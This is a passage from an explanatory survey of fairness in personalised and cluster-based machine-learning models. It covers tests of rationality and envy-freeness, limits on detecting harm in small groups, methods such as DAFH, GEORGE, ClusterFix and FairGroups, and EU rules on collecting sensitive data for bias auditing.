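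The model without sex and age predicts that everyone is healthy. The personalised model gives older men a score b, adds f for women and y for young people, and predicts illness when the total is above zero. To get the other three groups right, it needs b below zero, and b + f and b + y above zero. But a young woman's score is

b + f + y = (b + f) + (b + y) − b

which must then be above zero too. The model halves the total number of errors by being wrong about every young woman. Either the pooled model or the older men's predictions would have been right about all of them, so the example violates both rationality and envy-freeness.

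### Causes and tests

In this example, the model is too simple to represent an interaction between sex and age. Giving each combination of sex and age its own adjustment would remove all 24 errors. Such an adjustment isn't always enough, because a group may also need a different weight on another feature. If blood pressure is a strong sign of illness in one group and a weak sign in another, adding a constant to one group's scores can't correct for the difference.

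Model selection is another cause. Suppose a pooled model makes 20 errors in each of two groups of 100 people, and the developer has two candidates for a personalised model. The first makes 24 errors in group A and 8 in group B, and the second makes 16 and 20. A developer who minimises total errors will choose the first, which makes 32 errors rather than 36, even though it harms group A and the second would harm neither group.

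Suriyakumar and colleagues also describe cases where the harm appears only after deployment. In one, a group has 130 positive and 120 negative cases in the population, but the training sample happens to have 60 positive and 65 negative. The personalised model therefore predicts a negative result for the whole group and makes 130 errors, compared with 120 under the pooled model. A change in the population after training can have the same effect.

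Checking for fair use requires training only one extra model, without the group attributes. The developer then compares error rates on held-out people. For rationality, the starting assumption is that the group is no worse off:

H₀: R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h_0)

The developer reports a violation of rationality if the data give strong enough evidence against it. One way to judge the evidence is to resample the held-out people repeatedly and see how much the difference varies. Envy-freeness needs a similar test for each ordered pair of groups, so six groups require 6 tests of rationality and 30 of envy-freeness. To limit false alarms, the developer can divide the significance threshold by 36, the total number of tests, which lowers a 10% threshold to about 0.3%.

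A model passes a test like this when there is no evidence of harm. If the attribute is sensitive or expensive to collect, it makes more sense to assume that the group gains nothing from its use, and to require evidence of a benefit before asking people for it.

### How common the harm is in medicine

Suriyakumar and colleagues ran these tests on six clinical datasets, with groups defined by age and either sex or HIV status. For each dataset they trained nine personalised models, one for each combination of three model types and three ways of using the group attributes. In the most common setup, a logistic regression with a separate adjustment for each attribute, at least one group had a statistically significant violation in its error rate on four of the six datasets. At least one group had a significant violation on five of the six when the measure was how well the model ranked patients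 or how reliable its risk estimates were.

These counts are only a rough guide to how often the problem occurs. Some violations may be false alarms, since the threshold was 10% and there were many comparisons. The tests could also have missed real harm in small groups. The heart-disease dataset has only 181 patients, so dividing a fifth of them among four groups leaves about nine patients per group.

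No way of using the attributes reliably avoided harm. On a dataset of patients with cardiogenic shock, in which the heart suddenly can't pump enough blood, the standard regression harmed older men. Giving each combination of sex and age its own adjustment fixed that but harmed older women. On an intensive-care dataset, training a separate model for each combination of age and HIV status lowered the overall error rate by 0.4 points but raised one group's error rate by 23.3 points.

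They also examined a model that predicts whether patients with acute kidney injury will die. The data covered 2,066 people in intensive care who needed continuous dialysis, about half of whom died. Adding sex and race to a logistic regression lowered the overall error rate but raised it by 2.7 points for black men and 1.9 points for men of other non-white races. These figures are approximate because the paper's text and table disagree on some of them. Men in the second group would have had a 5.6-point lower error rate if they had reported any other race.

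Doctors often justify "race correction", the practice of adjusting a clinical score for a patient's race, by saying that it makes predictions more accurate. Here it did so for only some patients. Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend using race in a prediction only where there is evidence that doing so helps, while still collecting it to check how well the model works for each group.

Giving the harmed groups the pooled model's predictions removed the violations of rationality. Giving each group the best of three models (pooled, personalised or trained only on that group) helped much more, cutting black women's error rate by over 30 percentage points. The benefit for new patients is probably smaller, because the models seem to have been chosen using the same test data that measured the gain.

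The results for Black women also show how little rationality can guarantee. The personalised model was wrong for 55.5% of them, which is worse than tossing a coin, but adding race and sex still counted as a gain for them because the pooled model was wrong even more often.

### Groups too small to test

Harm is hard to detect in small groups. Suppose two models disagree about 10 of the 49 men under 30 in the sleep apnea data. If both were equally accurate, a given model would be right about at least 7 of those 10 men 17% of the time, and about at least 8 of them 5% of the time. A one-sided test at the 10% level would therefore detect a difference only if the split were at least 8 to 2. That split would mean a difference of 12 percentage points in the group's error rate, whereas the actual difference was 2.8 points.

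Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues, in *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, study how far this problem goes. They define the benefit of personalisation as the smallest gain that any group gets:

γ = min_g [R_g(h_0) − R_g(h_g)]

In one example using the Adult dataset, adding sex, race and immigration status to a logistic regression lowered the overall error rate on new data from 19.5% to 19.3%. But the error rate rose for six of the eight groups, including by 2.8 points for a group of 667 non-white men.

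Their main result concerns tests that try to distinguish a model with γ below zero from one that gives every group a gain of at least ε. They prove a lower limit, in the hardest case, on the average of a test's false approval rate and its missed gain rate. For a gain of 1 percentage point and a dataset of all 8 billion people on Earth, the limit is 13% with 18 binary attributes and 97% with 19. They conclude that with 50,000 people, a reliable test can handle at most three attributes.

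The figure of 97% can't be right as stated, because tossing a coin gives an average of 50%. Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, prove a newer limit that never exceeds 50%. For yes-or-no predictions and d groups of m people each, it is

½ · [1 − √((1 + ε²)^m − 1) / (2√d)]

or zero if this is negative. By this formula, testing breaks down somewhat earlier. With 8 billion people, the limit is 6% for 16 attributes and 49% for 17. With 50,000 people, it is already 30% for two attributes and 42% for three.

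These limits are very pessimistic because they assume the hardest case, in which exactly one of the two models is right about each person. In practice, a pooled model and a personalised one usually agree about most people. If they disagreed about 10% of 50,000 people, the same calculation would give no limit for three attributes and a limit of 21% for four. Developers can therefore learn more from checking how often their two models disagree than from a general rule about the number of attributes.

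Cornelis and colleagues applied their method to hospital data on about 13,000 intensive-care patients, divided into four groups by age and race. Adding age and race to a model that predicted whether a stay would exceed three days raised the error rate for younger non-white patients by 2.2 points, or about 15 of the 696 people in that group. The limit was above 40% for the 0.2-point gain they wanted to detect, so no test could reliably show that personalisation helped every group. When the model instead predicted the length of the stay as a number, every group gained slightly. The limit was then below 5%, because the size of an error carries more information than whether a yes-or-no answer was right.

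### Individuals and favourable decisions

Some members of a group may be worse off even when the group as a whole clearly gains. If a new model corrects 20 predictions in a group of 100 but gets 15 others wrong that were previously right, the group's error rate falls by 5 percentage points, but 15 people are worse off. Ustun and colleagues describe their conditions as ensuring that a majority of each group would choose its own model. For yes-or-no predictions, this is true only among people for whom the two models give different predictions. The other 65 people in this example get the same prediction from both models, so they have no reason to prefer either.

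Zafar and colleagues raise the possibility of requiring that every individual prefer their own treatment. Balcan and others have studied envy-freeness for individuals, which requires that nobody prefer the decision someone else gets. This could suit advertising, because people want to see different ads. It is much too strict for loans if every applicant wants one, since anyone refused would envy anyone approved. The lender could satisfy it only by giving everyone the same chance of approval.

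Loans also show why accuracy can be a poor measure of what people want. Suppose 60 of 100 women would repay. The women's model approves 55 of them and 5 women who would default, so it makes 10 errors, counting the 5 women it wrongly rejects. The men's model would approve 58 women who would repay and 14 who would default, so it would make 16 errors. The women have no reason for envy by Ustun and colleagues' definition, but they do by Zafar and colleagues' definition, because the men's model would approve 72 women instead of 60.

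Neither definition is right for every purpose. A woman who would default may want the loan anyway, or she may be better off without a debt she can't repay. Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions don't fit cases where people prefer a particular prediction to an accurate one. The conditions fit diagnosis better, since a patient usually benefits from a correct result even when it is bad news. Most of the evidence for this kind of harm comes from medicine.

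### Models for clusters

This section has so far assumed that the developer knows people's groups. If a lender instead trained a model for each cluster, people could be harmed in the same way. Clustering puts each person with others who have similar features overall, but another cluster's model may better capture how that person's features relate to repayment.

In a hypothetical group of 200 applicants, 80 earn $20,000, 20 earn $50,000 and 100 earn $80,000. Half the applicants at each income have an existing loan. At $20,000, those with an existing loan default and the rest repay. At the two higher incomes, those with an existing loan repay and the rest default, perhaps because an existing loan at those incomes is a sign of a good credit record.

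With income in tens of thousands of dollars and the existing loan recorded as 0 or 1, the best k-means clustering into two puts the applicants on $50,000 with those on $20,000. The centres are at $26,000 and $80,000, so the boundary is at $53,000. The lender then trains a simple model for each cluster that looks only at whether the applicant has an existing loan. These are the numbers of errors:

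| Model | 80 people on $20,000 | 20 people on $50,000 | 100 people on $80,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Own cluster's | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Other cluster's | 80 | 0 | 100 | 180 |

Training a model for each cluster cuts the total from 80 errors to 20, but all 20 are about people the pooled model got right. As with the young women, the other group's model would also have been right about all of them.

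A check of whole clusters would miss this. The lower-income cluster has 20 errors with its own model and 80 with either alternative, so it satisfies both rationality and envy-freeness. If the 20 people on $50,000 were the only members of a racial minority, the cluster models would be wrong about the entire minority and still pass both tests. When groups are recorded, Ustun and colleagues avoid this problem by testing every combination of attributes, even when several combinations share a model. A lender without data on those attributes can't do this.

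A lender with records of past repayment could still look for sets of people, such as those near the boundary, for whom another cluster's model works better, and use that model for them. Multi-group learning similarly overrides a model that does badly for some group. The lender could go further and choose the groups while training the models, so that group membership depends on predictions as well as similarity. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* takes this approach.

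## Experiments that train models on clusters instead of recorded groups

The two main ways to train on clusters are to give each cluster its own model, or to train a single model for everyone and use the clusters to decide which errors count most.

### Learning the groups and the models together

In *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, Cai, Khalili and Zhang don't fix the clusters in advance. Their method, DAFH, trains a group classifier, which assigns each person to one of K groups, together with a logistic regression for each group. It doesn't use race or sex. The aim is to achieve rationality and envy-freeness in the groups it learns, by maximising

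(1/K) · Σ_k { [R_k(h_0) − R_k(h_k)] + (1/K) · Σ_j [R_k(h_j) − R_k(h_k)] }

As before, R is an error rate, h_0 is the pooled model and h_k is group k's own model. The first bracket is what group k gains by using its own model instead of the pooled model, and the second is what it gains by using its own model instead of group j's.

Moving one person changes the size of two groups, which makes this hard to optimise. Cai and colleagues therefore divide by the total number of people instead of by each group's size. The pooled model then drops out, because its errors are the same however the method groups people. What remains is equivalent to maximising

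2 · (accuracy of people's own models) + (average error rate of all K models over everyone)

The second term rewards errors. Suppose there are two equal groups, and each group's model is correct for 80% of its own members. If each model is also correct for 80% of the other group, the total is 1.6 + 0.2 = 1.8. If that second figure drops to 40%, the total rises to 1.6 + 0.4 = 2.0, although nobody gets a better prediction. DAFH can therefore reduce envy by making the other group's model worse.

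Cai and colleagues found that the group classifier tended to put most people in one group, so they added a penalty for unequal group sizes. They also proved that the best learned groups do at least as well on the original objective as the recorded groups, if the features reveal the recorded groups and the group classifier is flexible enough to pick them out. This is unsurprising, since the method could then choose the recorded groups.

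Another theorem limits how far the objective on the training data can be from its true value. With two groups, the smaller one needs about 9,900 people to guarantee a difference of at most 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Some of the paper's datasets have fewer people than that in total. The proof also treats the models as if the developer had chosen them before seeing the data.

### Learned groups against k-means

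To test DAFH, Cai and colleagues measured the share of people for whom their own group's model does at least as well as the pooled model and every other group's model. On the Arrest dataset, which records whether each of 7,214 criminal defendants was arrested again, the share with four groups was 88.8% for DAFH and 72.1% for k-means with a separate model for each cluster. On Adult with two groups, it was 90.7% for DAFH and 88.8% for k-means. DAFH had the higher share in all 15 comparisons, which covered five datasets with two, three or four groups.

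However, the measure counts ties as success. A yes-or-no prediction is either right or wrong, so a person counts as a success if their own model is right or if every model is wrong. The measure is therefore equal to accuracy plus the share of people whom every model gets wrong, and subtraction gives that share:

| Dataset and number of groups | Method | No other model does better | Accuracy | Every model wrong |
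|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 2 | DAFH | 90.7% | 83.4% | 7.3% |
| | k-means | 88.8% | 82.9% | 5.9% |
| Adult, 4 | DAFH | 94.0% | 81.0% | 13.0% |
| | k-means | 86.0% | 82.6% | 3.4% |
| Arrest, 4 | DAFH | 88.8% | 65.8% | 23.0% |
| | k-means | 72.1% | 65.4% | 6.7% |
| Violent, 3 | DAFH | 95.4% | 83.2% | 12.2% |
| | k-means | 85.3% | 83.6% | 1.7% |

On Arrest, DAFH leads by 16.7 points, but 16.3 of those points come from defendants whom every model gets wrong. Those defendants have no reason to switch models, which is hardly a benefit. A developer could score 100% on this measure by giving every group the same pooled model. The measure also gets harder to satisfy as the number of models grows, because each extra model might be right about someone by luck.

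Accuracy is a better guide to what people gain, and the two methods were similarly accurate. K-means was more accurate in four of the 15 comparisons: Adult with three groups (by a hundredth of a point) and four groups, and Violent (a dataset on rearrest for violent crime) with two and three groups. DAFH was more accurate in the other 11, usually by about a point or less. Its largest lead, 4.1 points, was on a dataset of only 1,000 German borrowers.

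The comparison probably favors DAFH slightly. Cai and colleagues tried many combinations of settings and reported the one that scored best on their measure for each dataset, and they don't describe using separate data to choose it. They also report DAFH's accuracy on Violent with two groups as 81.9% in one table and 83.2% in another. K-means reached 83.8%, higher than both.

DAFH also has an advantage that has little to do with grouping. Its group classifier is a small neural network, which can represent more complicated patterns than the pooled logistic regression. In the extreme, the network could send likely repayers to a model that approves everyone and likely defaulters to a model that refuses everyone, so the groups would just be predictions. This can't have fully happened on Arrest, because both models were wrong about some of the same people, which is impossible if one approves everyone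 and the other refuses everyone. But Cai and colleagues didn't compare DAFH with a pooled neural network, so it's unclear how much of the gain in accuracy came from the groups.

### Splits by recorded attribute

Cai and colleagues also split people into two groups by a recorded attribute and trained a logistic regression for each. Here is the accuracy of the main alternatives:

| Dataset | Recorded attribute | Pooled model | Split by attribute | Two k-means clusters |
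|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Race | 81.3% | 80.7% | 82.9% |
| Arrest | Race | 63.8% | 62.0% | 64.9% |
| Violent | Race | 81.4% | 79.9% | 83.8% |
| German borrowers | Sex | 70.7% | 65.9% | 73.2% |
| Bank | Age | 88.9% | 88.8% | 88.9% |

Splitting by the recorded attribute gave lower accuracy than the pooled model on every dataset, though the difference on Bank is negligible. K-means did better than the recorded split on the other four. (The figures come from several tables, and the results for the same method sometimes differ between tables by a point or more, so small differences mean little.)

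This is some of the more direct evidence that clusters can make better groups than recorded attributes. The result makes sense if the relationship between people's features and the outcome varies more with, say, age and work history together than with race. Weak training may exaggerate the differences, since the pooled model's 81.3% on Adult is low for that dataset. But both kinds of split leave each model with less data, so weak training alone doesn't explain why k-means did better than splitting by race.

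However, these accuracies are averages over everyone, so they don't measure whether the cluster models served Black defendants as well as white ones, or whether they narrowed any gap between them. Cai and colleagues also counted violations of rationality and envy-freeness, and found none for DAFH on Adult, Arrest or Violent. Ustun and colleagues' tree, which uses recorded attributes, had none on Adult, one on Arrest and two on Violent. But each method's violations are counted over its own groups, so DAFH's count could miss a group that it harmed. Some of the gains may also come from very few people. On Adult, DAFH's largest gain was 11.11 points and its figure for envy was 5.56 points, which would correspond to two people and one person out of 18.

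The learned groups on Arrest partly followed recorded attributes. One had a noticeably higher share of non-white men under 45, and the other had more non-white women aged 25 to 45. Cai and colleagues then built two groups by hand, putting those men in one and those women in the other and dividing everyone else at random. In this comparison, accuracy was 62.5% with the hand-built groups, 62.0% with groups split by race, and 64.7% with DAFH. So this simple combination of race, sex and age didn't account for most of DAFH's advantage over the race split.

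Cai and colleagues' artificial data suggest when ordinary clusters should be enough. Each person has two hidden attributes and two features, and each feature mostly reveals a different attribute. A positive outcome goes with higher values of both features if the attributes match, and lower values if they don't. Splitting by either attribute alone leaves both patterns in each group. By calculation, four k-means clusters would put about 98% of people with others who share both attributes, and a linear model for each combination of attributes would be right about 97% of the time. Cai and colleagues don't report k-means results for these data.

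None of the baselines imposed demographic parity or equalised odds on the recorded groups. The study therefore compares ways of forming the groups on which separate models are trained, but does not test whether clusters can replace a supervised fairness constraint.

### One model with clusters as labels

Separate models are impractical when a cluster is small. A developer can instead keep one model and try to improve it where it does worst. GEORGE, the method that Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, propose, does this without group labels:

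1. Train an ordinary classifier, for example to recognise blond hair in photographs.
2. For each photograph, take the numbers that the classifier computes just before its final prediction. Cluster these separately for blond and non-blond people. GEORGE chooses the number of clusters automatically, then splits them further in search of small groups and discards splits that look spurious.
3. Train a new classifier to make the average loss in its worst cluster as low as possible:

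   min over models of max_c (1/N_c) · Σ_(i in c) loss(i)

   where N_c is the number of people in cluster c.
4. During training, keep the version that does best on its worst cluster in held-out data.

This resembles socially fair clustering, which also minimises the highest average over groups, but GEORGE averages prediction errors instead of distances.

Sohoni and colleagues tested it on image tasks where models tend to make more errors on a rare group. One task is to tell water birds from land birds when 95% of the birds appear on the matching background. Another is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 after most of the 8s have been removed. A third uses photographs of celebrities, in which only 6% of the blond people are men. The table gives accuracy for the worst-performing group, and the last column shows results for the same training method using the true groups instead of clusters.

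| Task | Ordinary training | GEORGE | True groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 63.3% | 76.2% | 90.7% |
| Digits | 93.9% | 95.7% | 96.8% |
| Blond hair | 40.3% | 53.7% | 89.3% |

Training on clusters closed about half of the gap on the birds and about a quarter on blond hair. It lowered overall accuracy slightly, from 97.3% to 95.7% on the birds and from 95.7% to 94.6% on blond hair. Training on the true groups lowered both figures further, to about 93%.

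On a fourth task, diagnosing skin cancer, GEORGE and training on the true groups both made almost no difference to performance on the hardest cases. The clusters were still informative. Many of the harmless lesions had a coloured patch in the image, which made them easy to classify. In 70% of runs, GEORGE also separated a cluster of harmless lesions without patches, at least 77% of which had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in each other cluster. The dataset's creators hadn't labelled patch-free images by difficulty, and a doctor could use the cluster to set a safer threshold for such cases.

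### Where the representation decides the result

The weak result on blond hair fairly clearly comes from the makeup of the cluster that best matched blond men. It contained 88% of them, but only 14% of its members were men, so minimising the loss in that cluster mostly meant helping blond women. The earlier calculation for a small minority gave a similar result.

Because the classifier had learned to predict hair colour and not sex, Sohoni and colleagues changed only the representation used for clustering, replacing the classifier's internal features with embeddings from BiT, a network pretrained on a large and varied collection of images. The best-matching cluster was then 93% men and contained 68% of all blond men. Accuracy for the worst group rose from 53.7% to 87.3%, within about two points of the accuracy achieved by training on the true groups.

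This is the strongest evidence in favour of using clusters as group labels, but it also shows that clusters only work when the data encodes the group. A general image network probably encodes sex because it's one of the more visible differences between faces. A table of incomes and debts may not contain anything that distinguishes protected groups as clearly.

Group labels can help even if the developer uses them only to choose among versions of the model. On the birds, choosing the version with the best true worst-group accuracy in held-out data raised GEORGE's result from 76.2% to 83.8%. On blond hair, with the original features, the same change added only about one percentage point. A small labelled sample can therefore help the developer choose a better version, but it can't compensate for clusters that mostly contain the wrong people.

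The clusters also understated the problem, because the worst cluster mixed men and women. For the ordinary classifier, accuracy on blond hair was 95.7% overall, 56.7% in the worst cluster and 40.3% in the worst true group. The worst cluster was still a far better guide to accuracy in the worst true group than the overall average was.

In theory, a developer can improve a model for a group without putting each person in the correct cluster. Suppose 10% of a class belongs to a minority, and someone's features imply a 30% chance of being in it. The developer can give that person a weight of 30%/10% = 3 when averaging the model's errors for the minority. Sohoni and colleagues prove that doing this for everyone gives an unbiased estimate of the minority's average error.

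These weights would also fix Awasthi and colleagues' example, where guesses at gender created a false 100-point gap. Among people who would repay, the feature behind the guesses was equally common in men and women. If the chances of being a man or a woman were calculated separately for repayers, they would be the same with or without the feature, and the gap would disappear. The right chances are hard to find without labels. The proof assumes that each group has its own normal distribution in the feature space, but the experiments in the table use ordinary clusters instead.

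### Clusters that don't contain the minority

GEORGE can help a rare group only if some cluster contains enough of its members. Capitani, Bolelli and colleagues (2024) argue in *ClusterFix* that the group's members may be scattered over many clusters. Their example is recognising whether someone in a photograph is wearing a necklace. The training data have 18,525 women with necklaces but only 1,239 men with necklaces, and an ordinary classifier was right about 2.7% of the men with necklaces.

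ClusterFix begins with a network trained to represent images without using any labels for the task. It divides the photographs by the correct answer and runs k-means on each part, with eight clusters. It then trains one network to predict both the answer and each photograph's cluster. Everyone in cluster c gets the weight

w_c = (average loss on the answer + γ · average loss on the cluster) / N_c

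where γ sets how much the second task matters. Capitani and colleagues had noticed that photographs whose cluster is hard to predict are more likely to belong to the groups that ordinary training serves badly.

Suppose one cluster has 9,000 people and a combined average loss of 0.2, and another has 1,000 people and a combined average loss of 0.6. Each person in the smaller cluster then counts 27 times as much as each person in the larger one, and the cluster as a whole counts three times as much. This method gives every cluster some weight, whereas GEORGE concentrates on the worst one.

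Capitani and colleagues compared the methods on ten attributes of the celebrity photographs, with groups defined by sex and the correct answer. They also used the bird images, once to predict the bird and once to predict the background. These are the accuracies for the worst group:

| Task | Ordinary training | GEORGE | ClusterFix | Worst-group training on true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necklace | 2.7% | 13.8% | 55.6% | 24.3% |
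| Average of ten attributes | 41.1% | 59.1% | 76.8% | 71.7% |
| Birds | 62.4% | – | 74.0% | 80.8% |
| Backgrounds | 73.3% | – | 86.6% | 85.3% |

On the celebrity photographs, ClusterFix did better by an average of 5.1 points than a method that was given each person's sex. Without the necklace results, that lead shrinks to 2.2 points. On the bird data, using the true groups still worked clearly better.

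ClusterFix also has the extra prediction task and a gentler weighting rule, and Capitani and colleagues didn't try that rule with the true groups, so its results don't show that clusters are more informative than the true groups. BPA, an earlier clustering method that uses similar weights without the extra task, averaged 73.1% on the ten attributes, also slightly above the method with true groups. This suggests that the rule for using the groups can matter as much as their accuracy.

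Some of ClusterFix's benefit may not depend on finding the minority. When Capitani and colleagues removed every bird on an unusual background from the training data, ClusterFix still did better than BPA on such birds in the test data. Among people without necklaces, men and women also remained fairly easy to tell apart in the final network's features. The network could therefore improve its predictions for men without losing the information about sex, which many fairness methods try to remove.

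### Balancing clusters against a parity penalty

The goal of these image experiments is high accuracy for the group that the model predicts least accurately. Achieving that doesn't necessarily help a lender that must equalise approval rates, because better predictions for that group can leave the rates just as unequal.

Fair class balancing concerns gaps between protected groups. Yan and colleagues showed that common ways of balancing training data, such as duplicating the records of people with rare outcomes, can make unfairness worse. They proposed balancing clusters as well, and reported that this improved fairness while keeping predictions accurate.

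A later test was much less favourable, and it included a supervised fairness constraint. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Fair Classifiers Without Sensitive Attributes*, ran Yan and colleagues' code on three datasets. They compared it with a neural network whose training included a penalty on the relationship between its predictions ŷ and the recorded attribute s:

| Σ_i (s_i − mean of s) · (ŷ_i − mean of ŷ) |

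The penalty is zero when the average prediction is the same for both groups, so it pushes the model towards demographic parity. The groups are women and men in Adult and the law-school data, and racial groups in COMPAS. The task in the law-school data is to predict who passes the bar exam. Each cell below gives accuracy, followed in brackets by two gaps in percentage points. The first gap is between the groups' average predictions, and the second is the same gap among people whose true outcome is positive.

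| Method | Adult | COMPAS | Law school |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness step | 85.6% (8.9, 4.6) | 68.1% (17.1, 24.2) | 80.5% (1.6, 4.2) |
| Penalty on recorded groups | 84.5% (5.8, 4.0) | 67.4% (12.2, 15.4) | 80.1% (0.4, 1.4) |
| Fair class balancing | 56.0% (12.0, 14.1) | 60.1% (15.1, 20.3) | 72.2% (1.2, 2.8) |

The penalty on recorded groups gave higher accuracy and smaller gaps of both kinds than fair class balancing on all three datasets. On COMPAS, the penalty cut the first gap by 4.9 points and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, while fair class balancing cut the gap by 2.0 points and lowered accuracy by 8.0. On Adult, balancing the clusters widened both gaps.

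These results count against fair class balancing, but are weaker evidence about clusters in general. About three quarters of the people in Adult earn less than the $50,000 threshold, so predicting a low income for everyone would be about 75% accurate, far better than 56%. The low accuracy might come from changing the mix of outcomes in the training data, or from a problem in how Zhao and colleagues applied the code. The law-school gaps are also weak evidence because they varied so much between runs.

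Zhao and colleagues describe the method in one place as a way to prepare the data and in another as a penalty on cluster differences, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. A cleaner test would apply the same penalty to recorded groups in one model and to clusters in another, then evaluate both models on the recorded groups.

*Protected Attributes Tell Us Who, Behavior Tells Us How* (2022), a paper on models that predict students' success, criticises balancing recorded groups because it treats demographic attributes as a proxy for how students behave. The paper instead clusters students by behaviour and adds copies of student records from underrepresented clusters. One version first balances the demographic groups within each behavioural cluster, then balances the clusters. A school could use this version to continue accounting for demographic groups, but only if it had recorded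 them.

### Methods that need no clusters

A developer who only wants to help people whom the model serves badly may not need to form groups. Hashimoto and colleagues' *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) describes a method that protects every group above a chosen size by giving more weight to people with high losses. However, these people's outcomes may simply be unpredictable. For example, a borrower with an excellent record who defaults after an accident has a high loss, but giving that borrower more weight does little to improve the model's predictions.

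Adversarially reweighted learning (Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, 2020) instead looks for patterns in a model's errors. A second model searches for regions of the data where the first does badly, and the first then gives those regions more weight in training. An error on a single borrower does not form a pattern, though errors on many borrowers with similar features might.

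Zhao and colleagues included this method in their comparison. They also tested their own, FairRF, which puts the covariance penalty on recorded features that an expert believes are related to the missing attribute. For sex in Adult, they used age, marital status and relationship to the rest of the household. The format is the same as before:

| Method | Adult | COMPAS | Law school |
|---|---|---|---|
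| Adversarial reweighting | 86.1% (14.1, 3.4) | 67.2% (28.6, 19.7) | 81.1% (2.2, 2.9) |
| FairRF | 83.2% (6.6, 2.5) | 66.1% (14.3, 16.6) | 79.6% (0.7, 2.3) |

Adversarial reweighting kept accuracy high and narrowed the gap among people with positive outcomes, but it widened the gap in average predictions on every dataset. Lahoti and colleagues designed it to help the worst-served people, not to equalise predictions, so the wider gap isn't really a failure. A lender therefore needs to decide which kind of fairness it wants before choosing a method.

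FairRF came much closer to the penalty on recorded groups, but its theoretical guarantee is fairly weak. If a related feature has a correlation of ρ with sex and the predictions are uncorrelated with that feature, the predictions' correlation with sex can still be as large as √(1 − ρ²), which is 0.44 even for ρ = 0.9.

On Adult, penalising randomly chosen features reduced the gap in average predictions to 5.7 points, compared with 6.6 for the features the expert chose. The expert's features did better on the other gap, and on COMPAS they did better on both gaps and on accuracy. Someone who knows which features reveal race or sex can therefore do better than the clustering method in this test without recording anyone's group, but the evidence that this knowledge caused the improvement is mixed.

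### Groups chosen by disparity

Clusters of similar people needn't differ in how a model treats them. Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables*, group people by measured disparity instead. They study skin tone, which varies continuously, so any division into groups is partly arbitrary. Their method, FairGroups, tries different cut-off points and chooses the ones that maximise

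Σ_k P(group k) · [P(Y = 1 | group k) − P(Y = 1)]²

where Y is the decision or outcome. With two groups that make up shares π and 1 − π of the population, this equals π(1 − π) times the squared gap between them. A 20-point gap between two equal halves scores 0.010, while a 40-point gap that affects only 5% of people scores 0.0076. The method would choose the first division, so it can overlook severe treatment of a small group.

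Shilova and colleagues trained a network on 84,602 photographs of women to predict whether annotators had labelled them "attractive". They chose this label to illustrate the method because it is known to be biased. The network's predictions were less favourable for darker skin. They then adjusted its scores to make the groups' score distributions more similar, using three ways of dividing skin tone into six groups, including the Fitzpatrick scale, a standard set of categories, and k-means clustering of the disparities measured in narrow bands of skin tone. The last column measures the dependence between predictions and skin tone, from 0 (independent) to 1 (one fully determines the other).

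| Groups used for the adjustment | Accuracy | Dependence on skin tone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 0.126 |
| Fitzpatrick scale | 78.2% | 0.095 |
| k-means on disparities | 78.3% | 0.065 |
| FairGroups | 78.1% | 0.039 |

The data-driven groups worked better than the standard categories at almost the same accuracy. The choice of groups can also change which disadvantaged groups an analyst notices. When Shilova and colleagues divided skin tone by both lightness and hue, a standard set of four groups showed one disadvantaged group, while FairGroups found two, including one whose rate of favourable predictions was about 20 points below average.

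A method that searches for large disparities will find some by chance, especially in small samples. Chance seems unlikely to explain much here, since the sample is large and the groups found in a second collection of photographs were similar. But both tests used the same network, so the similarity shows only that this network's bias was stable, and other models might need different groups.

FairGroups can't help a lender that lacks data on race or sex. It needs each person's skin tone to form the groups and again to adjust each new prediction. The k-means version has the same requirement, because it groups bands of skin tone by disparity rather than grouping similar people.

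## Audits that use clustering when protected attributes are not recorded

An organisation can also use clusters to inspect a deployed model without retraining it. The auditor looks for clusters in which the model makes unusual decisions or many errors, then examines who is in them. This appeals mainly to organisations without group data, which are common. For example, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of AI medical devices approved in the United States, which found that fewer than 4% came with information on race or ethnicity.

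### Why group data are missing

US credit law bars most lenders from asking about race or sex, and companies elsewhere often lack the data too. Andrus and Villeneuve, in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, describe privacy laws that set strict conditions for collecting sensitive data, and company lawyers who advise against it when the rules are unclear. Liability also deters companies, because one that discovers discrimination and has no plan to fix it may be easier to sue. Even when companies ask for the data, many people decline to answer.

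Andrus and Villeneuve argue that collecting more demographic data can do harm. Organisations may reuse the data for another purpose. In 2019, the US government built a tool from prisoners' demographic and criminal records to guide programmes for reducing reoffending. In 2020, it told prison officials to use the tool when choosing whom to move to home confinement. The categories can also be wrong for detecting discrimination. If people are discriminated against because of the race others take them to be, data on the race they report may not reveal the discrimination. A company that holds the data can also pick a definition of fairness that it already meets.

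These objections are strongest against open-ended collection by companies and weaker against a small sample held by a trusted third party, which Andrus and Villeneuve consider promising. Clustering raises some of the same objections. If a lender's clusters did match race closely, the lender would in effect have a record of race that no applicant had agreed to provide.

### What EU law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of "special categories" of data, including ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* that sex and age are not on the list. A European lender therefore faces a higher legal barrier to comparing ethnic groups than to comparing women and men.

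The EU's AI Act created an exception for detecting and correcting bias, but according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it originally covered only providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced it with a new Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as developers and users of other AI systems and models. The change took effect in July 2026. Anyone relying on the exception must show that using the data is strictly necessary and meet six conditions:

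- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical measures limit reuse and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under documented controls.
- No other party receives or can access the data.
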